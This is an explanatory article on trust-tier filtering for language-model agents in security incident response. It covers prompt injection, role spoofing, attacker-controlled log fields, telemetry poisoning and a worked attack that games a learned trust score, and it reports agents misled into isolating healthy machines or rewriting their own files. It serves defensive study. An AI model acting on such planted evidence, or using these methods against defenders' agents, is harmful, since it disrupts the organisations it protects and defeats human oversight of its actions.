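# Trust levels for the evidence that language-model agents act on

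## How an agent collects evidence and acts on it

Trust-tier filtering is a method for deciding which evidence may justify a language-model agent's next action. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop to request and read material such as documents and logs, and at some point changes something in the world, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network. Its evidence sources differ greatly in how easily an outsider can tamper with them. Anyone with an email address can send a company a message, but adding a false login to the company's sign-in log would normally require breaking into the system that keeps the log. Trust-tier filtering gives each source a trust level and lets the agent take a drastic step only when sufficiently trusted evidence supports it. Researchers have developed the idea furthest in security incident response, the work of finding and stopping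 break-ins to computer systems.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents use the same basic loop. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model responds with more tokens, which are turned back into text. If that text is a final answer, the turn ends. If it is a request for a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

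The model can access a log or a firewall only by outputting a request for other software to carry out, so the request can be checked before the software acts on it.

The prompt also grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so an email that the agent fetched at its second step is still there at its twelfth, when the model is choosing which machine to disconnect. A long case eventually fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, and Codex then replaces the history with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and the harness used it as the new input. A claim from a stranger's email could then appear in the summary in the model's own wording, with no record of its source.

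### One stream of text

Everything the model reads in a case forms a single sequence: the instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output, and every email and log line that a tool has fetched. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that a set of formatting rules called the chat template turns a conversation into this sequence of tokens. The template opens and closes each message with special tokens that only the template can insert, and it typically puts a role word such as "user" or "tool" right after the opening token. If someone types the characters of a special token into an email, those characters become ordinary text tokens, not the special token.

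A message's role determines how much authority it has. Bolin lists the roles in OpenAI's interface, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) state in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model is meant to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it.

Role labels are too coarse for an investigation because they identify the channel a text came through but not its author. A stranger's email, a web log and a sign-in log are all labelled as tool output because they all come back from tool calls. Within the email, the greeting, a quoted reply and a pasted security bulletin appear as one block. A model that tracked roles perfectly would recognize that it should not follow instructions in any of this text, but it would still have to determine which parts are reliable.

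Models do not track roles perfectly. Edelman and colleagues point out that the task is easy in principle, because a model only has to look back to the most recent special token and read the role word that follows it. A two-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind current language models, could do this. The models they tested instead rely on a mixture of cues. Some come from the content of a message (short instructions are probably from a user, structured data probably from a tool), and others from formatting that resembles the template. Their explanation is that all these cues agree in ordinary training conversations, so a model that has learned an unreliable cue does as well as one that has learned the right cue until someone writes a text in which the cues conflict.

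Ye and colleagues looked for the same confusion inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The scores therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the text. This result comes from one conversation and one model, but when they repeated the test across several models, text in the style of a user also kept most of its "user" score inside tool tags.

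Researchers disagree somewhat about whether prompt injection can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token, so there may never be an equivalent fix for prompt injection. Edelman and colleagues are a little more hopeful, because they think a model could learn a sound mechanism but training has failed to instil it. Neither view gives a designer reason to rely on role markers to stop today's models from following instructions in a stranger's text.

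The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the system will later retrieve for someone else. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and they showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They also listed email as a delivery route. The concept is still in use, but the demonstrations involved systems from early 2023 and don't show how often current models follow such text.

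### Incident response

Large organisations usually have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers for signs of attack. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an incident as one that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority. Every login is an event, and a login by a thief with a stolen password is also an incident, though its record may look much like that of a legitimate login.

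The team works from telemetry, the records that computer systems produce automatically about sign-ins, running programs and network connections. Security products on individual machines compare this telemetry with rules that describe suspicious behaviour and raise an alert when something matches, but many alerts are false. According to *Carbon Filter* (2025), a single customer can face tens of millions of alerts a day, and the sorting system it presents cuts false alerts by more than 82%. That still leaves too many for a human team to read individually, which explains much of the appeal of automation.

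Until recently, automation meant playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that run when a given alert appears. They fail when an attack doesn't follow the expected path. In the 2026 workshop paper *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington describes the move from playbooks to agents that query telemetry, combine records from different sources, form a hypothesis and act on it. These agents are meant to do a junior analyst's work at machine speed and a fraction of the cost.

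Containment actions, which stop an incident from spreading, matter most here. An agent may isolate a host (disconnect a machine from the network), block a domain so that nobody inside the network can reach it, or reset an account so that a stolen password stops working. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security tools do some of this automatically, for example moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also note that high-impact decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, may belong to an organisation's leadership. If an agent is wrong about what a machine does, it may isolate the machine without realising that this is a high-impact decision.

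Each of these steps harms the organisation when it hits the wrong target. Addington describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an agent isolates a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole network. In the other, an agent blocks a Microsoft update server and leaves every machine in the company without patches. A milder version happened in October 2025, when Trend Micro, a security vendor, confirmed that its product was blocking legitimate Windows Update programs. A faulty detection file caused the problem, which affected programs rather than whole machines.

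An attacker can cause such a mistake deliberately. Instead of doing the hard work of breaking into a well-defended billing server, they can trick the defenders into disconnecting it. Addington tests agents on 50 synthetic incidents, five of which include spoofed logs that point to the organisation's own machines. But Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment is also risky, because it gives an intruder time to gain further access or compromise other systems.

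David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A model that reads mail from strangers would then have no privileged tools. This is sound advice for an office assistant, but an incident-response agent has to read the attacker's mail because it is part of the case. Barnes (2026) also stresses this in *OpenSec*, a simulated test environment for such agents. Taking away the agent's containment tools while it reads that mail would leave it able to investigate but unable to respond. Trust-tier filtering is a compromise in which the agent reads everything and keeps its tools, but the content of a stranger's email does not by itself authorize it to use them.

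### An example incident

In an invented example, a company employee receives an email from outside with a link to domain A, which an attacker runs. The linked page imitates the company's login screen and offers a file to download. On host H1, the employee types in a password and opens the file. A few minutes later, the attacker signs in to the employee's account.

Domain B belongs to the firm that handles the company's billing, and host H2 exchanges invoices with it every working day. At the foot of the email, the attacker has added what looks like a notice from a security firm, claiming that B is distributing malware and that H2 is already infected. Both claims are false. The notice is planted evidence, meaning a false statement for the agent to believe, rather than an injected instruction for it to follow.

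Such a notice could be genuine. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to take outside reports seriously, and give the example of a stranger who contacts an organisation to complain that one of its systems is attacking theirs. They also call for a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred. Here, the agent does that review and can read four evidence sources.

| Evidence source | What the agent can find there |
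|---|---|
| Mailbox | The email, with its link to A and the notice about B and H2 |
| Web-proxy log (web requests leaving the company) | H1 contacted A soon after the email arrived; H2 contacted B, as on every working day |
| Endpoint sensor log (programs and connections on each machine) | On H1, an unfamiliar program started from a download and connected to A; on H2, only the usual invoicing software |
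| Sign-in log | The employee's account signed in from an address it had never used before |

The right response is to block A, isolate H1 and reset the employee's account. Blocking B or isolating H2 would stop the company's invoicing without affecting the attacker.

Suppose an alert about H1 starts the loop. The agent fetches the alert and then the email, so its prompt now contains two accusations as tool output, one against H1 and one against H2. The model's next request might be to query the proxy log or to isolate H2, and a harness with no further checks would run either.

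Checking the logs is the better choice, but it does not automatically settle the matter. The proxy log shows H2 contacting B, as the notice would lead a reader to expect, and an agent looking for confirmation could stop there. But the entry shows only that the two machines communicated, which they do every working day, not whether B is malicious. The sign-in log may be the most reliable of the four records, but it has no bearing on H2.

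The central question is therefore which of these sources may justify which action. The email surely justifies querying a log, since a query disrupts nobody. It is much harder to argue that the email alone justifies blocking a domain, and harder still that it justifies taking a working machine off the network. Some cases fall in between and are difficult to judge, such as when a log entry seems to support a claim in the email.

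Trust tiers record the answers in a form that software can apply. Barnes uses three: untrusted, corroborated and verified. The word "tier" also has several other meanings in this literature. Barnes sorts injected texts into tiers T1 to T3, from crude to complex, and grades whole scenarios by tier of difficulty. In Addington, a Tier-0 asset is a machine whose loss would do the most damage, and a Tier-1 analyst is a junior member of staff. From here on, "tier" means only the trust level of evidence.

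## Telling attacker-controlled data from trusted telemetry

The logs in the example incident are generally more reliable than the email because the company's own systems produced them, but most log entries also contain some text that an outsider could have chosen. It is therefore better to judge each value separately, by who could have chosen it. If an adversary could have, the value is attacker-controlled data, even if it is harmless or correct. The test is who *could* have chosen the value because an agent in the middle of a case rarely knows who did.

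### The authorship test, field by field

When H1 requests a page from domain A, the company's web proxy writes a log record. The company trusts the proxy, but the proxy copies two fields straight from the request: the URL and the User-Agent, a line of text in which the requesting program identifies itself. Whoever controls that program can put almost anything in either field. The proxy takes the timestamp from its own clock, so the requester can't set it. The requester also can't fake the source address of a completed connection, because the proxy's reply would go to the false address and the connection would never open. An attacker can still choose which machine to connect from, so the address shows where a request came from but not who was behind it.

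An attacker can sometimes control a column in one log but not the same column in another. Many web servers receive requests through a second server, and some record the visitor's address from a header that the visitor can fill in.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies attacks on security teams' language models through log content, treats several log fields as attacker-controlled, including the User-Agent, the requested web address, the domain name in a lookup and the user name in a login attempt. Nobody needs an account to type a user name, and the log of failed logins may keep whatever the person typed. *LogJack* (2026) points out that any ordinary user whose input makes an application fail can write to its error log, because error messages usually repeat the input. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, attacked agents that maintain software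 systems, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises their method as sending crafted requests that planted misleading telemetry.

Some log entries are a line of prose with no separate fields. *NLLog* (2026), a system for spotting unusual log entries, divides such a line into a fixed template, written by the programmer, and variables, which an attacker may be able to set. In "Failed password for invalid user guest from 203.0.113.5", the attacker chose only "guest". But the line does not mark where the template stops. If the attacker types "guest from 10.0.0.7" as the user name, the line contains two addresses, and a language model reading it as plain text has to guess which one came from the software. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a log format that preserves the boundary by keeping the facts about what changed in structured records and storing free text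 separately, linked by a reference.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, turn the test into a formal rule. They set up a decoy, an Amazon storage bucket full of fake files that no employee has a reason to open. Any access to it starts an agent that reads the cloud provider's log and writes an incident report. Their threat model assumes that the intruder has working credentials and can author text that appears word for word in the log. They therefore divide the nine fields of each event into two sets:

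- **Provider-derived:** time, source address, access key, identity, bucket, operation and error code.
- **Client-supplied:** the name of the stored file and the User-Agent.

The intruder chooses which bucket to open and which operation to attempt, as well as what to name a file, but these values differ in what it takes to produce them. The intruder has to request a deletion with a credential to get one into the log, but can get a sentence into the log just by using it as a file name. A decoy that accepts uploads makes this worse, because it gives the intruder a place to write text that a defender's agent will read.

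Manivannan and Alharthi's system groups events into sessions using only provider-derived fields, so intruders cannot split up or merge their own activity by choosing what to write. They can still do so through timing, because a session ends after fifteen idle minutes. In one of the ten test scenarios, the intruder listed the files, waited twenty minutes and then fetched one, and the system reported two separate incidents. The design's other protections, such as shortening client-supplied text and marking it as data in the prompt, have not been implemented, and the tests did not include any injected text.

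For the example incident, the authorship test gives these answers:

| Evidence source | Field | Who sets the value | Could the attacker have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Sender's name, text, link to A, notice about B and H2 | The sender | Yes |
| Mailbox | Time of arrival, address of the delivering server | The company's mail server | No |
| Web-proxy log | URL that H1 requested from A | H1's browser, following the link | Yes |
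| Web-proxy log | User-Agent of H1's requests | The requesting program | Yes, once the downloaded program runs |
| Web-proxy log | Time of each request, internal address of H1 or H2 | The proxy | No |
| Endpoint sensor log | Name of the downloaded program | Whoever made the file | Yes |
| Endpoint sensor log | The program's start time and its connection to A | The sensor on H1 | Only after taking control of the sensor or the operating system |
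| Sign-in log | User name in a failed login | Whoever types it | Yes |
| Sign-in log | Time and source address of the successful login | The sign-in service | No, apart from choosing which machine to use |

"No" here means only that the attacker could not write the value. They may still have caused the event it records. An attacker with a program on H1 can make H1 connect to B, and the proxy will then correctly record that H1 contacted B shortly after contacting A. The attacker also controls which network address the name A resolves to, and could point it at B's server for an hour. A log that keeps only addresses would then accurately show H1 connecting to B's server when H1 contacted A.

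### Authentic, attacker-authored and true

People discussing trusted data often conflate three properties of a record, each of which can hold without the other two. A record is authentic if nobody has altered it since its stated source produced it, attacker-authored if an adversary chose its content, and true if what it states is the case.

Trend Micro's mistaken detections of Windows Update programs were authentic, because the product did produce them, but they were false and no attacker wrote them. If an intruder on the log server inserts an entry in which H2 downloads malware, that entry is attacker-authored but neither authentic nor true, because the proxy never produced it and the download never happened. If an analyst exports the sign-in log, finds that the server's clock was an hour slow and corrects the times by hand, the file is now true but no longer authentic, and no attacker wrote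 it. All three properties hold when an attacker uses a common scripting tool and leaves its default User-Agent in place, because the proxy then correctly copies an accurate description of the attacker's software.

Cryptographic protection of logs addresses only authenticity. The storage system in *Agent-Native Telemetry* detected all 500 alterations that its designers made to stored records. This helps against an intruder who edits old logs, but if a visitor supplied a false User-Agent, the system would preserve that too.

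A source whose claims are worthless as evidence can still reliably show that someone made them. The phishing email shows that someone sent an employee a link to A, though not that B is malicious. The mail server's own record shows when the message arrived and which server delivered it. Together, these facts justify searching for other employees who received the message and other machines that contacted A. Even the false notice has some value, because it suggests that the sender wanted the company to cut off B and H2.

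An agent should not discard attacker-authored text. Manivannan and Alharthi propose testing whether a crafted file name appears word for word in the agent's final report, and they count its absence as a failure because the report would be suppressing evidence. The agent must also preserve the attribution, even when its history is shortened to a summary. For example, the summary should record that an email claims B distributes malware, without stating the claim itself as fact.

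### How telemetry fails

The test so far depends on the recording systems working, but intruders do attack logs. *NLLog* explicitly assumes that its attacker cannot disable logging or change the fixed text of log messages. Manivannan and Alharthi likewise exclude attacks on the cloud provider's control systems.

A sensor on a compromised machine is the most exposed, because the intruder may control the software that produces its records. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes skilled intruders who erase particular log entries, run programs in memory without leaving a file, or falsify the record of which program started which. In the paper's system, a language model proposes missing steps in an attack, but ordinary code confirms a step only if it matches a record that the intruder did not tamper with. For a network connection, both addresses, both ports and the protocol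 must match exactly, and the times must be close.

When Zhao and colleagues wiped 70% of the targeted logs, the system found fewer of the real steps, but more than 84% of the steps it reported were correct. In 95.7% of investigations, it stopped safely and did not invent a chain of events. This depends on at least one independent source surviving, which in the example is the proxy. If an intruder erases H1's endpoint log, the proxy's log on another machine still records H1's connection to A.

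Missing records are harder to notice than false ones, and most have innocent causes. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests investigating agents under seven conditions, from full telemetry to selective deletion by the attacker. The other causes of missing records it covers include devices without sensors, logs that expire before anyone discovers the intrusion, and network records that sample traffic to save money. The case for leaving H2 connected rests partly on its endpoint log showing no unfamiliar program, which is evidence only if the sensor on H2 was running and its records arrived.

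An attacker can also send false records through a working pipeline. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. The attacker reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one. The paper recommends comparing the events that clients sent with the events that arrived, and looking for a single source that supplies most of the bad results. Comparing the events would expose records dropped or changed on the way, but not a client that the attacker controls, because the false events it sends arrive unchanged.

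*PECR* (Alam, 2026) gives the most systematic list of such attacks. It presents a method for deciding which software flaws to fix first in a company's wide-area network. People act on the method's output, but the attacks target the evidence, so they would work equally well against an agent. Alam's attacker can submit, delay, suppress or corrupt observations from any source they control, but cannot forge the credentials of an uncompromised source or change a finished decision record.

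| Attack | How it works | Main controls | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry poisoning | Forged or replayed observations | Authenticated sources, signed event numbers, comparison with independent traffic records | A compromised authoritative source submits plausible falsehoods |
| Contradiction injection | Observations that pass every check but conflict | Keep both extremes, lower the quality score, watch the rate of conflicts | A valid source uses up the analysts' time |
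| Path spoofing | Manipulation of network policy or of its deployed state | Compare intended and deployed policy, keep earlier versions | Whoever controls the policy system makes the false views agree |
| Freshness starvation | Suppressed or delayed feeds | Alerts for silent sources, quality that falls with age | Staff keep postponing low-confidence cases |
| Insider score gaming | An authorised owner changes the data | Separation of duties, permanent decision records | The owner misuses authority within their role |

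Alam calls this analysis a design argument, not a proof, and tested the method only on synthetic data. The last column of the table is still the most useful, because it shows that every attack remains possible in some form despite the controls. Telemetry poisoning remains possible because, as Alam writes, "authentication proves source identity, not truth".

A single planted contradiction can force a person to check a flaw's priority. The method scores each flaw from 0 to 100 as a weighted sum of nine factors. One factor, whether untrusted outsiders can reach the vulnerable service, has a weight of 0.195 and a value of 0.33 for internal access or 1 for internet access. If two valid observations disagree on that value, the method keeps both, and the score becomes a range 100 × 0.195 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 13 points wide. The middle priority bands are only 15 to 20 points wide, so one conflict will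 often leave a flaw straddling two bands, and a person then has to check it. When Alam hid 10% of the values at random, 47 of 100 records ended up in that position, and an attacker would choose which values to target deliberately.

The equivalent attack on a containment agent is to plant enough conflicting evidence about H1 that the agent keeps investigating. The attacker gains time without having to make H1 look clean.

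Using several sensors helps, but what they share matters. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run on a user's own computer and are allowed to rewrite the files that hold their memory, instructions and settings. An attacker who misleads such an agent can get it to corrupt those files using its own permissions. Chen and colleagues trust the core of the operating system and the monitoring software, which runs under a separate account that the agent cannot write to.

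The researchers recorded each run with five Linux monitoring tools. Before using the data, they required that every collector was healthy, that the software had traced at least 95% of file references to an actual file, and that processing had not excluded any write to the agent's own files. All 236 ordinary runs met these conditions with no recorded losses. The researchers then performed 16 test operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions, each on four kinds of file), and all 16 appeared in the combined record.

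This telemetry is about as good as a single machine can provide, but it did not reveal which changes were attacks. Chen and colleagues compared 21 successful attacks with 21 matching ordinary runs. In all 42, the record identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. They also looked, where they could, for a link from a file the agent had read to the change it then made, and found one in 12 of 13 attacks and 13 of 13 ordinary runs. The record could not show whether an attacker had induced the agent to make a change.

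All five tools also ran on the same operating system. Their agreement protects well against a faulty collector, but an intruder who controlled that operating system could make all five report false data, a case that Chen and colleagues exclude. For H1, a single record from the proxy may therefore be more useful than another sensor on H1.

### Hard cases

**A colleague's hijacked account.** Suppose the attacker uses the employee's stolen account to email the security team that H2 is behaving strangely and someone should disconnect it. The email comes from the company's own mail system and passes checks on the sender's address, and the agent may find years of genuine mail from the same person. But anyone signed in to the account could have written this message, and the sign-in log shows a login from a network address the employee had never used. The agent should treat everything the account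 sent after that login as attacker-controlled.

Whether the message can be trusted changes during the case. An agent that reads the message first and the sign-in log later has to withdraw whatever it concluded from the message. If the thief had worked from the employee's own computer, the sign-in log would have shown no unfamiliar address and the test would have given no warning. Phoning the employee is a better check than replying to the message, because the reply would go to the attacker.

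A **threat-intelligence feed** is a regularly updated list of domains, addresses and files that its publisher links to attacks. A signature can show that an entry came from the publisher, but who could have chosen the entry depends on how the publisher collects entries. If the publisher's analysts examine each domain themselves, the attacker has to deceive them or break in, but if the feed accepts reports from the public, the attacker can just submit B. The claim in the phishing email then reaches the agent a second time and looks like independent confirmation. Several feeds may list B because they copied the same report.

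An entry can also be out of date, for instance if B's server was once infected and its owner has since cleaned it. The feed reliably shows that the publisher lists B, but the strength of that listing as evidence about B depends on the publisher's methods, which the agent often cannot see.

Suppose a second company agent, which sorts incoming mail, reads the phishing email and opens a ticket stating that B distributes malware and H2 is infected. The ticketing system correctly lists the company's agent as the author, but the claims still come from the attacker, and the ticket doesn't show the outside address that made them look doubtful in the email.

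*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and software services, treats tickets, written procedures and chat transcripts as possible attack routes. It recommends that they never directly authorise a privileged action. An agent may use them as leads, but has to confirm or reject them against independent operational evidence.

Independence is the hardest part of that rule to satisfy. If the ticket cites a proxy-log entry, the first agent can look it up, but if the ticket cites nothing, the agent has to assume that an attacker could influence the ticket's claims as easily as the least reliable thing the second agent read. To trust the claims more than that, it needs the ticket's provenance, a record of where the content came from and what handled it on the way, which an author's name and a timestamp do not provide.

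## How sources are given trust levels

The authorship test shows which values an attacker could have chosen, but software can't use that result until someone converts it into a trust level. The crudest method is to write a table of trust levels in advance. Most of the other methods exist to correct some flaw in the table.

### A fixed table of source types

A fixed table assigns each type of source one tier, regardless of what the source contains in a particular case. The first two columns below form such a table for the example incident, using Barnes's tiers. No source starts as corroborated, because a claim reaches that tier only when other evidence supports it.

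| Evidence source | Tier | What the tier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Untrusted | The company's own mail server recorded the time of arrival and the delivering server |
| Web-proxy log | Verified | Whoever controls the requesting program writes the User-Agent |
| Endpoint sensor log | Verified | The attacker named the downloaded program, and may later control the sensor on H1 |
| Sign-in log | Verified | Anyone can type a user name into a failed login |

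A person can check the whole table in a minute, and an attacker can't raise the mailbox's tier by sending more or better mail. The table also handles the false notice about H2 correctly, because it treats everything in the mailbox as untrusted, however official it looks. But an attacker who knows the table will put the false claim in a web request instead, and the proxy will copy it into a verified log.

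The table also stays the same when the sources change. Addington calls fixed scores "brittle" because attackers move to sources that have become unreliable but still carry a high-trust label, such as a log collector that an intruder controls.

H1's endpoint log shouldn't get a single trust level, because the right level depends on what the agent wants to prove with it. An intruder on H1 may control its sensor, so a log showing nothing unusual is weak evidence that H1 is clean. An entry showing an unfamiliar program is still good evidence that H1 is compromised, because intruders have little reason to incriminate a machine they are using. They might, however, fabricate an entry that incriminates H2.

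### A level for each field

Addington's system, Agent-Lock, is a layer of software between an agent and the tools that carry out its actions. It keeps a separate trust level for each combination of source and field, so the proxy's timestamp can have a high level and the User-Agent in the same record a low one. The software attaches the source and field name to each value before the model reads it. (The sample code in the paper's appendix looks up trust by source alone, which would put the two fields back on the same level.)

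Most of these levels follow directly from the authorship test, which marks a field as untrusted if an attacker could have chosen its value and verified if not. The URL in the proxy log is harder to classify because an attacker could have chosen it, but it is also the proxy's evidence that H1 contacted A. The designer therefore has to split the field. The proxy had to connect to the URL's domain to fetch the page, so if the log shows a completed connection, the domain is verified as the place H1 reached. The rest of the URL is untrusted because the proxy only passed it on, and it could contain a sentence addressed to the agent.

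Sometimes the trust level also has to depend on the type of event. For example, the user name in a login event has to match an existing account only if the login succeeded.

A conclusion is at most as trustworthy as the least trustworthy field it depends on. "H1 contacted A at 10:42" depends on the proxy's clock, H1's internal address and the completed connection, all of which are verified. "H1 contacted A using a known attack tool" also depends on the User-Agent, which is untrusted, so the whole conclusion is untrusted.

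The main difficulty is keeping the table of trust levels up to date. A company that collects 40 kinds of log with 30 fields each would need to assign 1,200 levels, and more if it distinguishes between types of event. A software update or a new server in front of an old one can change who sets a field without changing how the log looks. The table will then be wrong, and nobody will have a reason to check it.

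### Separate ratings for the source and the report

A level for each field still depends only on where a statement came from. It takes no account of whether the statement is plausible. Intelligence officers have long rated these two things separately using the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. A letter rates the reliability of the source, and a number rates the credibility of the particular report. Dragos, in a forum post, reproduces the definitions from STANAG 2511, a NATO standard of January 2003. In shortened form, they are:

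| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: may not be independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
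| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: lacks confirmation but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
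| F | Cannot be judged: no past use | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The rater has to judge the letter and the number independently. A report from a usually reliable source is B2 if it is probably true, and B6 if there is no basis for judging it. F and 6 mean that the rater can't judge the source or the report, not that either is bad. A stranger's new email address is rated F, while an address that has sent false reports before is rated E. Software that converts the letters into a descending scale would therefore rank the unknown sender below the one with a record of false reports.

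In the example, the notice about H2 might rate F4, because the sender is new and H2's logs show only its usual work. H1's connection to A might rate B1, because the endpoint sensor and the proxy recorded it separately. The email from the employee's hijacked account, which claims that H2 is behaving strangely, might rate B4, with a B because the account has sent genuine messages for years and a 4 because the claim conflicts with the logs.

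A single probability can hide whether the support for a report comes from its source or from confirmation elsewhere. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a reported event was under each combination of ratings, leaving out F and 6. On average, they gave A3 and C2 a probability of 74% and E1 75%, though their estimates varied most for E1. An agent that stored only "about 75%" couldn't tell these cases apart, although they call for different next steps. With A3, a very reliable source has reported something that nobody has confirmed, so the agent should look for a second record. With E1, the source is unreliable and all the support comes from elsewhere, so the agent should check whether the confirming sources are really separate, because an attacker can make a lie look like E1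 by sending it through two channels.

Samet drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He suggested replacing the two scales with a single quantitative estimate of how likely a report is to be true, taking the source's reliability into account, and 21 of the 37 captains also favoured a single scale. That is reasonable for a commander who only wants to know how likely an attack is. An agent needs the separate ratings because it also has to choose what to check next and withdraw its conclusions if a source turns out to be compromised.

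Alam's method for prioritising software flaws rates the evidence for each factor by multiplying scores for freshness, completeness and provenance, then combines these ratings into a confidence value between 0 and 1. It reports this confidence beside the flaw's priority score instead of multiplying the two. Multiplication would give a flaw with a score of 80 and a confidence of 0.4 a result of 32, the same as a flaw with a score of 40 and a confidence of 0.8. The first flaw is probably urgent but has poor evidence, and it would drop from the "High" band to the "Low" band. An attacker could also lower a flaw's priority by delaying a data feed, because the freshness score falls as data ages. The method sends flaws with a high score and low confidence to a person for verification, and it does not treat flaws with a low score and low confidence as safe.

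Security teams can already store both the letter and the number as machine-readable tags, which *Admiralty Scale* provides as part of a set of labels for MISP, a platform for sharing threat information. Assigning the ratings properly is harder. Samet describes an army field exercise, reported in 1968, in which 87% of ratings fell on the diagonal (A1, B2, C3 and so on) and B2 alone made up 74%. A number that almost always matches the letter adds almost no information. When Samet gave 37 captains one rating and asked them to estimate the other, only ten treated the two as independent, and 24 said they couldn't truly judge them separately. A designer could avoid some of this overlap by having software assign the letter from a table and leaving only the number to an analyst or a model.

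People's judgments of evidence also depend on whether they are asked about its trustworthiness or its accuracy. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts compare items that were rated good on either source reliability or information credibility and poor on the other. The analysts favoured the item with the better source in all three comparisons when asked how trustworthy the information was. When asked how accurate it was, they favoured E1, the item with the more credible information, over A5 and showed no significant preference in the other two comparisons. People filling in a single "trust" field for an agent's evidence may therefore be rating different things.

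The credibility scale is also weak in incident response, because a report rates lower if it conflicts with the target's established behaviour, and a break-in usually changes that behaviour. The first true report that H2 was infected would probably rate as doubtful, while a false report could rate as possibly true if it fitted H2's usual traffic.

### Trust learned from outcomes

The Admiralty letters depend partly on a source's record, which somebody has to remember and keep up to date. Agent-Lock automates this. It keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each combination of source and field. After an action, it labels the outcome of the evidence behind it GOOD or BAD, for instance by whether later evidence confirmed an attack and whether the action was safe. It then updates the score:

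- **Good outcome:** new trust = (1 − η) × old trust + η
- **Bad outcome:** new trust = (1 − η) × old trust

The rate η, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much a single outcome changes the score. Addington also clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping has no effect if the score starts in that range, because each new score is a weighted average of the old score and either 1 or 0.

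Addington gives no values for η or for the threshold above which a source may justify a disruptive action. Suppose that η is 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 and a new source starts at 0.5. After n good outcomes in a row, its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ:

| Good outcomes | Trust score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.785 |
| 9 | 0.806 |

The source passes the threshold after nine good outcomes, and an attacker can supply them. The attacker rents nine cheap servers, probes the company from each, and puts an accurate description of the attack tool in the User-Agent. The agent blocks the servers and cites the User-Agent as evidence. Each block is correct, so it counts as a good outcome. The source has then passed the threshold, and the attacker can use the tenth entry to lie about B.

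Agent-Lock slows this attack somewhat, because it updates trust only after an action it has allowed. Until the User-Agent reaches the threshold, its trust level can rise only through actions that don't require trusted evidence, or when the agent cites it alongside a trusted field to justify an action. The second way works if a single outcome label applies to all the evidence the agent cited, as Addington's description suggests.

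The attacker may not even need to do this much. The score is assigned to the field rather than to the person who wrote the value, so accurate User-Agents from honest visitors raise it, and the attacker can then exploit that trust.

A bad outcome also lowers the score only mildly, from 0.806 to 0.726, and three more good ones bring it back to just over 0.8. A source with 36 good outcomes has a score so close to 1 that the agent can take three harmful actions in a row on its evidence before the score drops below the threshold. The drop may take even longer, because somebody has to discover that an action was harmful before the system can record a bad outcome. If the attacker also planted evidence that later appears to confirm the false claim, the system will record a good outcome instead.

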